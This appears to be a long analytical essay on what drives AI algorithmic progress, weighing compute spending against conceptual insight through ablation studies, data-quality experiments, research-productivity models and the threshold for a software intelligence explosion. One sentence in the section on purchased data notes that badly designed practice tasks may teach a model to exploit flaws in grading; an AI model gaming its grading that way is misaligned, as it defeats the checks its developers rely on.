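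On the available evidence, software has probably contributed more than compute to progress at Anthropic since about 2025. It is much less clear whether this is true of the whole industry since 2012, and the older studies suggest that it isn't.

### Why software's share is not the share of insight

Companies use compute to find better algorithms, as well as to train the models that use them. The statement that "algorithms dominated" is therefore consistent with Kaplan also calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It does not settle the question in favor of the conceptual insight account.

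A rough calculation suggests that the training figure can leave out nearly all of a company's spending on compute. An Nvidia H100 chip at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. By You's figures, Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 came to almost $10 billion, so even a run at the 10^26 ceiling would have cost about 1.4 percent of it. Serving customers took a large part of the rest, but billions of dollars remained for experiments, practice tasks and generating training data. In a regression, the results of that spending would count as software.

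The essay *My picture of the present in AI* makes the distinction explicit. It attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms, but it treats algorithmic progress as the joint product of labour and experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to put weights on the two:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

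If a company doubles its research labour and multiplies its experimental compute by five, the pace of its software progress triples under this formula. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of that increase comes from the additional compute. The weights on labour and compute are assumptions and could be quite wrong. But under any similar formula, a company can buy much of its software progress, which is consistent with the commercial reinvestment account.

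Other parts of the software share have little to do with insight either. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data, according to Epoch AI. No obvious new algorithm explains Gopher's tenfold advantage over later models. The 41-fold differences that Mertens and colleagues found within companies can't come mainly from secret ideas, because a company can use its own ideas in every model it trains. The differences more likely reflect each model's purpose, how carefully engineers tuned it, and luck.

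Similarly, when Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches measured the quality of machines and the education of workers more carefully in the 1960s, much of Solow's remainder, which had looked like technical change, turned out to be investment. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI, which would mean matching each company's efficiency gains with its spending on experiments, data and staff. Until somebody does, a software share of 50 or even 90 percent is compatible with either explanation.

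## Experiments on which innovations produced the efficiency gains

Statistical studies compare models that differ in dozens of ways, so they can estimate how fast software improved but not which improvements mattered. Researchers can identify those improvements by training models and changing one thing at a time. The results also help show how much AI progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones.

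### Ablations and scaling experiments

In an ablation, researchers remove one innovation from a modern training recipe, train the model again, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. If the full recipe needs 10^15 FLOP and the reduced one needs 1.4 × 10^15, the innovation makes training 1.4 times as efficient. The result strictly applies only to the model size they tested.

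A scaling experiment repeats the comparison at many sizes and fits a curve to each method:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve and α its steepness. With E subtracted, each method's curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Two methods with the same α have parallel lines, and the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. A newer method with a larger α is a scale-dependent innovation, because its line is steeper and the saving grows in proportion to C^(α_new/α_old − 1).

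### Many small gains and one very large one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to know what produced the 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho and others (2024). The ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3.

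| Change | Purpose | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer, not after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW in place of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the size of each parameter's updates separately | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding in place of the original kind | Tells the network how far apart two words are | 1.44 times |
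| SwiGLU in place of GeLU | A different rule for which signals pass on | 1.17 times |
| RMSNorm in place of layer normalisation | A simpler way of normalising | 1.09 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how fast the model learns during training | Under 1.05 times |

Even these modest gains do not multiply. The separate results implied that a "retro" transformer with four modern features reversed would need 3.55 times as much compute, but when the researchers built one, it needed only 1.33 times as much. Testing features one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The researchers compare reversing a single feature to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the original Ford. The 1.33 figure is uncertain, since it comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, and individual training runs gave 2.7.

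The scaling experiment produced a much larger effect. It compared the modern transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading recurrent design before 2017. To reach the same loss as the transformer, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so a thirtyfold increase in compute roughly quadrupled the gain. A November 2026 revision changed these figures to 7.9 and 29. In the revision, α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, which means that switching from the LSTM to the transformer made the curve much steeper, while all the later refinements together hardly changed its slope.

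Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the Chinchilla correction without running an experiment. They assumed DeepMind's 2022 formula for loss was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice on model size. The waste is slight around 10^20 FLOP, reaches a factor of 3.7 at about 10^22, and then grows roughly with the square root of compute.

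They also allowed a factor of 2, from other people's studies, for mixture of experts, a design that sends each word through only a few of the network's many parts. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2023, the revised estimates combine as follows:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2 (mixture of experts) × 1.3 (the rest) ≈ 3,400

The published total gain is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The widely quoted 91 percent comes from the first version, which extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and found a 21,400-fold gain. Both percentages are shares of the gain from the innovations that the study covered. Every model trained on the same collection of web text, so the study could not measure gains from better data. The 22,000-fold rise that the researchers set out to explain is 6.5 times the published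 total.

The exact share also depends on other uncertain estimates. If the small refinements had produced a 2.7-fold gain instead of 1.3-fold, and the total were the same, the two large changes would account for about 80 percent. But mixture of experts may also be scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20, both growing with compute. Counting mixture of experts would raise the share of scale-dependent ideas and spread it over three ideas instead of two.

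### From 10^17 to 10^23

The total depends on extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the review by Ho, points out that the experiments covered 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and that the LSTMs stayed below 10^17. Even the 26-fold gain seems to rely partly on a fitted line, because to match a transformer that used 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17, far more than any LSTM in the study used.

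Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated total gain when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed and varied the difference in slope by 25 percent either way, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain at both ends of that range, so the ranking of the innovations is much more certain than the size of the total.

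The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. The study used one with a single layer, which did better than two layers at these sizes. Thousands of researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for large LSTMs. The LSTM's line might have been steeper if someone had. Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. A 2021 study of speech found steeper curves for transformers, while a 2022 study of translation found little difference between designs.

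Scale dependence also helps explain why the regressions found such steady progress. Suppose a developer adopts the transformer with mixture of experts and then only increases its compute budget. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, with mixture of experts counted as a constant twofold gain. A regression that compares new models with old ones may therefore count the effect of a larger budget as algorithmic progress, which would also inflate estimates of the returns to research. In the first version of the study, the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP.

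### Small models as a guide to large ones

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, using two versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected some innovations to help models of any size and others to help only large ones.

| Innovation | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
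| Layer normalisation | 1.84 times | 1.42 times |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 times | 1.35 times |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 times | 1.00 times |
| All three together | 3.48 times | 1.80 times |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 times | 0.93 times |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 times | 0.96 times |

The combined gain of almost 3.5 times is the study's best-known result, and Sanderson and colleagues took it as evidence that AI could keep improving if governments restricted chips. But the gain fell by about half when the model doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the innovations work equally well at every scale. Multi-query and sparse attention, which save memory or skip some comparisons between words, harmed the smaller model and gave a gain of about 1 in the larger one. The figures for the larger size are doubtful, because both modified models finished with a lower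 loss than the unmodified one, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the study's own formula.

FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data but barely changes the number of operations, so the measure mostly misses its benefit. Its measured gain is about 1×, even though it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has tested many more ideas. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR's analyst used Claude to sort the records by how original the ideas were. Shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting, and moderate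 ones, which take some expertise, together produced about a 21-fold speedup. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

Small changes thus account for about 89 percent of the contest's progress on a logarithmic scale, almost the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues found. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one stretch of the contest, each saving between half a second and four seconds. The two findings are compatible because the contest began with a transformer and fixes the model's size and training text. An idea that helps only in a much larger model could not win it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay from the team behind the MIT experiments, estimates that efficiency at this size has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019 and finds no record in the contest that clearly depends on scale.

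Much of the contest's early progress came from catching up with what others already knew. Techniques that contestants imported from published research gave a speedup of 6.7 times, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and inventions gave 1.6. One run now takes less than a fifth of a chip-hour, or about 40 cents at $2 an hour, so a contributor can try hundreds of ideas without an investor. Companies can also automate the search. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in a branch of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. They used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips and reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, a 2 percent improvement that came almost entirely from compute.

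It is uncertain whether such gains persist in large models, even for Muon, the contest's most successful invention. Muon is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters in response to its errors, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon and nine other alternatives with AdamW, the usual choice, after carefully tuning each one. The best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Earlier papers had often claimed twofold gains, largely because they compared a new optimizer with a badly tuned old one. In one common recipe, correcting a single setting made AdamW itself twice as fast.

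A 1.1x gain would still save about $13 million on the $140 million run in the earlier example. But the result suggests that many small published improvements are partly illusory or shrink at larger scale, which strengthens the case that a few large ideas mattered most.

### How much of it was better data

None of these experiments changed the training text. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress came from improving that text, and that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. According to Epoch AI's summary of the argument, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, targeted at the tasks they want models to do well. To show how much money is involved, Millidge cites Surge AI, which sells training data written by human experts and had more than $1 billion in revenue.

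Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes a direct test. The experimenters trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP on combinations of openly published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, because a loss measured on one text would favour whichever collection resembled it. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text increased efficiency 12-fold, while the same change in recipe increased it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data produced about 65 percent of the total gain.

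These gains overlap more than the article's description of them as "mostly independent" suggests. If they were fully independent, they would multiply to a 44-fold improvement. The measured improvement from the complete 2019 combination to the complete 2025 one was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The comparison also favours data because it starts in 2019, after the transformer had arrived. Model design would have had a larger share if the experimenters had started with an LSTM.

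Large models may also benefit less from careful data selection. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with and without the usual filters. The strictest filter removed about 98 percent of the text. Models with 15 million parameters did better on filtered text, however long they trained. Models with 330 million or more eventually did better on unfiltered text, and even benefited from extra pages of randomly shuffled words.

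This is a serious objection to applying the 12-fold figure to frontier models, but it doesn't make filters useless today. Mohri and colleagues predict that a full archive of 240 trillion word fragments would beat its filtered version only at about 10^30 FLOP or more, which is 10,000 times the ceiling Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate study at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP that claimed a tenfold gain for one carefully filtered collection, while most common collections were within a factor of three of each other. Data therefore still matters at those sizes, though the gain is probably less than 12-fold. The experiments also provide very little evidence about other ways of improving data, such as adding expert answers or practice tasks, which is where companies now spend the money.

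Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He separates improvements to the core learning method from techniques for handling long texts, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as RLHF that can't be measured as efficiency gains. He argues that hardware optimisations have a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. They are also easy to count twice. If a company buys more chips and their utilisation falls from 60 to 40 percent before engineers restore it to 60, the engineers may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain that is already included in the growth of compute.

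Byrnes checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for about $73, roughly one six-hundredth of the original cost. He suggested this division:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (data)

If hardware is left out, data would account for about 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes offered the factors only as one plausible combination, and he has never trained a language model. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain from better text over a similar period at only 2 to 4 times if the amount of text stays the same. It attributes much of the rest to using text well, for instance by not training on the same pages many times. Byrnes's estimate also conflicts with a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic gains were running at about fourfold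 a year. Byrnes suspects double counting, but Amodei could see results that outsiders couldn't.

### Is purchased data money or insight?

If the test is whether another funded group would have got the same result, the gains from paying 1,000 doctors to write model answers should be credited to money, because any rival with the same budget could hire similar doctors. The gains from distillation should mostly be credited to money too.

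A company that wants its models to write better software can order thousands of practice tasks, but choosing the right ones is harder, and badly designed tasks may teach the model to exploit flaws in the grading. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that training environments improved over the previous two years mostly because laboratories learned what to build. If he is right, measuring progress by payments to data suppliers would overstate how much of it money bought directly.

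Still, this kind of knowledge looks easier to buy than a new network design. Greenblatt also observed, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, that many past improvements to training text are ones automated researchers could find by testing one collection after another. Such a search takes compute and paid staff, and more of either should speed it up. The public collections improved fairly steadily between 2019 and 2025, and different groups built on each other's filters. This is consistent with competent teams being able to find these improvements by trial and error. Most progress in training data therefore fits the commercial reinvestment account.

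### Ideas that need large budgets

The transformer is harder to attribute to either commercial reinvestment or conceptual insight. The revised curves from Gundlach and colleagues can be used to calculate how much a better design or a larger budget would have achieved alone.

| Predicted loss | 10^18 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.37 | 3.23 |
| Modern transformer | 3.73 | 2.68 |

Starting from an LSTM with 10^18 FLOP, the new design alone lowers the loss by 0.64, and 10,000 times more compute alone lowers it by 1.14. The table also puts the enormous efficiency gains in perspective. Between the two budgets, the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer rises from about 90 times as much to well over a thousand times as much, but the difference in loss actually narrows slightly, from 0.64 to 0.55. The multiplier grows because every further reduction in loss costs the LSTM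 so much more compute. (A small reduction may matter more when the loss is already low, so this does not prove that the transformer became less useful.)

These figures suggest that money alone might have produced much of the progress, but it is doubtful that anyone would have spent it on LSTMs. LSTMs leave much of a chip idle, which a count of operations doesn't reflect. They also offer investors a worse return, since ten times more compute removes about 14 percent of the avoidable loss for an LSTM and 19 percent for a transformer. Dwarkesh Podcast makes the related point that much of the value of later work on models lay in keeping very large training runs stable and fast enough to finish, which made large budgets usable but hardly shows up in experiments on small models.

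Larger budgets make scale-dependent ideas easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would stand out at modern scale, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good version. If so, growing budgets would probably have exposed the idea eventually. But somebody would still have had to try it, and testing ideas at large scale is expensive. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory without the compute for large tests can't tell which of its ideas will fail this way, and it may also discard an idea that would have worked only in a larger model.

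## How much research effort each gain takes

If money can produce ideas, we also need to know how much research effort each idea takes and whether that amount is rising. Economists usually study this with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995, and people who study AI have since applied it to algorithmic efficiency.

### The Jones model

In this model, the growth rate of a technology depends on how much research people are doing and on how far the technology has already come:

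growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and I is the amount of research effort. θ is a constant for everything else that affects how easy the subject is.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises the rate by only 41 percent, perhaps because the extra researchers repeat each other's work. If λ were zero, discoveries would arrive at the same rate regardless of spending, which is the strongest version of the conceptual insight account.

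The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as the technology improves. If β is 1, doubling A halves the percentage growth that the same number of researchers produce. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.

So spending more on research produces more ideas as long as λ is above zero, but when β is also above zero, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Suppose both exponents are 1, and a company's research effort and algorithmic efficiency are each growing fourfold a year. If the company freezes its research effort, efficiency will grow 2.4-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third. To keep efficiency growing fourfold a year, the company has to keep quadrupling its research effort every year.

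The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When growth is steady, the left side of the equation doesn't change, so the two terms on the right have to cancel out. That requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of the technology, and therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

If λ is 1, each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The research needed quadruples each time if r is 0.5, doubles if r is 1, and rises by about 40 percent if r is 2.

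### Chips, corn and the American economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and two other economists (2017) measured how fast the research effort needed for each gain has risen. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by skilled workers' wages to get the number of researchers it could have hired.

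Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing by about 35 percent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving every ten years. The total fall was 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide definition of research and 26-fold on the broadest.

| What improved | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
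| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, counting only seed research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 |

Chips have the lowest β in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's, because density rose about three-million-fold over the period while yearly research effort rose only 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for research because demand for better chips was growing so quickly. Moore's law is thus a good example of what the commercial reinvestment account predicts, with sales funding ever more research and each gain taking more effort than the last, by a fairly predictable amount.

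The research effort needed for each gain doesn't always rise from the start. By one of the study's measures, the productivity of cancer research rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. Language models are a young technology too, so their early record may be a poor guide to how much effort later gains will take.

### Did the research cause the growth?

These calculations assume that research effort caused the growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested that assumption on US economic data and found little support for it. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The test could not rule out a λ of zero. A supporter of the insight account could read the same record as ideas arriving at their own pace while companies hired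 more and more researchers without speeding them up. There are good reasons to doubt this reading, since it is hard to see how chips would have improved without engineers, but those reasons don't come from the economy-wide statistics.

Computer chess provides better evidence. Contributors to Stockfish, a free chess program, propose small changes, and a network of computers called Fishtest plays thousands of games to test each one. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests a day. From 255 measurements of the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which puts r at about 0.83. If λ were zero, a result this strong would occur about once in 250 tries.

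A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the testing speeds up progress by about 31 percent. Since the tests are experiments run on computers, this comes close to measuring how much experimental compute speeds up progress. The researchers point out that causation might run the other way, because people may run more tests when they expect improvements. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. The idea came from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, so a count of Fishtest's experiments leaves out the work behind the largest single advance.

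Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by its testing growth of 23 percent a year gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate of 0.83. This shortcut is valid only when growth has settled at a rate that rising effort can sustain. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Most of Stockfish's progress must have come from easier early gains, which the shortcut counts as the result of growing effort. The same error could easily affect estimates for language models, because most of those estimates use the shortcut.

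For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–22 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–19 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
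| Linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

The middle estimates are all above 1, so software research seems to get harder more slowly than most research does. But a count of authors leaves out the computers they used. If experimental compute grew faster than the number of authors, as it very likely did in computer vision, research inputs also grew faster than the number of authors did, and the true r is lower than estimated.

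### Why it matters whether r is above 1

An r of 1 becomes an important threshold if AI systems take over the research from people and the stock of chips stays fixed. In the simplest models, doubling efficiency then lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is above 1, the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, so it arrives sooner than the last, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The value of r therefore helps determine whether a software intelligence explosion is possible.

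Estimating r for a company requires a single growth rate for all its research inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the inputs' growth rates, weighted by the company's spending on each. Suppose a company spends equally on researchers and experimental compute. If its research staff triples in a year and its experimental compute grows 5.3-fold, its inputs as a whole have grown about 4-fold, or √(3 × 5.3).

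Take fourfold growth in inputs as an illustration. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6 times a year, as the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index estimated, then

r = log 6 / log 4 ≈ 1.3

The experiments with LSTMs and transformers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest slower progress. Epoch AI works their original result out at 2.23 times a year for the largest models, which gives

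r = log 2.23 / log 4 ≈ 0.6

One of these values is above the threshold and the other is well below it. The growth of inputs is also uncertain, and the table shows how much the answer can change.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Inputs grow 3 times a year | 4 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

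In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, which puts r on the threshold. They don't know how companies divide their research spending among the inputs, so they provisionally chose threefold input growth, which also suits an efficiency estimate made in 2024. But in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, r has fallen unless efficiency growth has sped up to match.

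Anson Ho's range for efficiency growth, from 2 to 50 times a year, would allow any r from 0.5 to 2.8 if inputs grow fourfold a year. That range is too wide to justify confidence that a software intelligence explosion will or won't happen.

The value of r is also weaker evidence than one might expect on whether money or insight drives progress. An r of 0.6 would mean that ideas are quickly getting harder to find, but a company whose budget grows fast enough could still find them at a steady pace. The insight account requires a stronger condition, either a λ close to zero or discoveries so irregular that no budget can produce them on schedule.

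A few people have tried to measure the cost of a gain directly. METR interviewed contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that each 1 percent of speedup takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Those results date from July 2026, and newer agents may well keep making progress for longer. The results still show that an average cost can be misleading, because the agents' gains became more expensive once the easy improvements ran out.

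### Do bigger training runs inflate r?

The most serious objection to these estimates is that scale-dependent innovations save more compute as training runs grow, without anyone discovering anything new, but r is calculated as if research produced the whole gain. This makes the estimate of r too high for predicting what would happen if the stock of chips were fixed and training runs could no longer grow much.

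Davidson illustrates the problem with made-up numbers for mixture of experts. In the example, the technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it, and 4 times as efficient after companies have increased training compute a thousandfold. An analyst looking back from the later date would record a fourfold gain from research, although the same discovery would have improved efficiency by only 10 percent if compute had stayed fixed.

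Epoch AI notes that two corrections to estimates of r work in opposite directions. Earlier estimates assumed that efficiency was growing threefold a year, but Ho now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold, which would roughly double r. Accounting for scale dependence lowers the estimate by an unknown amount. After weighing both, Ho considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though still possible.

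In November 2026 Davidson replied that the bias is probably small, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Frequent measurement reduces the bias because a company that compares its current methods with those of three months earlier measures each innovation's benefit only once, at about the size of training run for which it was adopted. After that, both sets of methods include the innovation, so any later growth in its benefit doesn't affect the comparison. In the mixture-of-experts example, if training compute grows fivefold a year, the gain would rise from 1.1 to only about 1.2 in three months.

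He also described how a company could remove the bias. In his example, a company's 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods, and its 2025 model used 10^25 FLOP, a third as much as its 2026 model. The company should train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain that counts for a fixed stock of chips is 2.5-fold.

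Because r depends on logarithms, a drop from 3.3 to 2.5 with inputs growing fourfold a year lowers r from 0.87 to 0.66, or by about a quarter. That could easily move an estimate across the threshold. Measuring four times a year would shrink the error to roughly a quarter of that size. Davidson's argument therefore holds for companies that measure this way, but not for the public estimates, which compare models released years apart. No company has published the figures he asks for.

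Growing budgets might also have caused scale dependence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to enormous training runs because companies were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as university groups with few chips already do. If this explanation is right, the historical record understates what researchers could find without more compute. Forethought likewise treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward. The explanation would also mean that money influences which ideas people find, as well as how many.

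### Can researchers make up for a lack of chips?

All these values of r treat research effort as a single quantity, but it consists of people's work and experimental compute, and more of one may not make up for a shortage of the other. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the two inputs combine as follows:

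research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company with enough researchers can always do more research without more chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps research however many people the company hires. The table shows what happens if a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute, with equal weights on both.

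| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, though only DeepMind's data cover the whole period. They report 27 yearly observations in all. For each company and year, they collected the number of employees, typical pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. If compute gets cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

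With compute measured in plain FLOP, the estimate of σ was 2.58, so when labour became 10 percent more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 28 percent more compute per employee. If this estimate is right, a large supply of researchers, human or artificial, could speed up progress a great deal without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need to test ideas in models nearly as large as the best ones. Researchers might learn little about a model trained in 2024 from an experiment that was large enough in 2018. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its experimental compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers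 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same records give opposite results because the price of a FLOP fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. The largest training runs grew faster than chips improved, so an experiment at that size became more expensive, even relative to researchers' rising pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they were buying FLOP, they were switching to the cheaper input, as companies do when inputs are substitutes. If they were buying large experiments, they were spending more on an increasingly expensive input that staff could not replace.

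Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This gives every company the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, even though the second estimate is meant to measure how companies trade off experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu therefore warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate fell from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which indicates complements, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

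Evidence from the history of particular methods leans towards compute and research skill being complements. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past innovations and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho similarly argues that people could have thought of RLHF and the training behind reasoning models while models were small, but that trying them on GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time. On the other hand, researchers sometimes learn about large models from small ones, as when Porian's group recovered the Chinchilla rule with a modest amount of compute. If researchers keep getting better at this, skill can replace some of the compute.

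If labour and experimental compute are strong complements, an idea contributes nothing unless someone can afford to test it, so the budget for experiments limits the pace of insight. That would favour the commercial reinvestment account for most of the period since 2020, when experiments became so expensive. But a company with plenty of chips and few ideas worth testing would gain little from buying more chips, and there the insight account would still hold. If labour and compute are instead good substitutes, a small group of unusually able researchers could keep up with much richer rivals, as many people believed DeepSeek had done. A rich company could also hire more researchers, however, so substitutability would support the insight account only if the ability that matters is too rare to buy.

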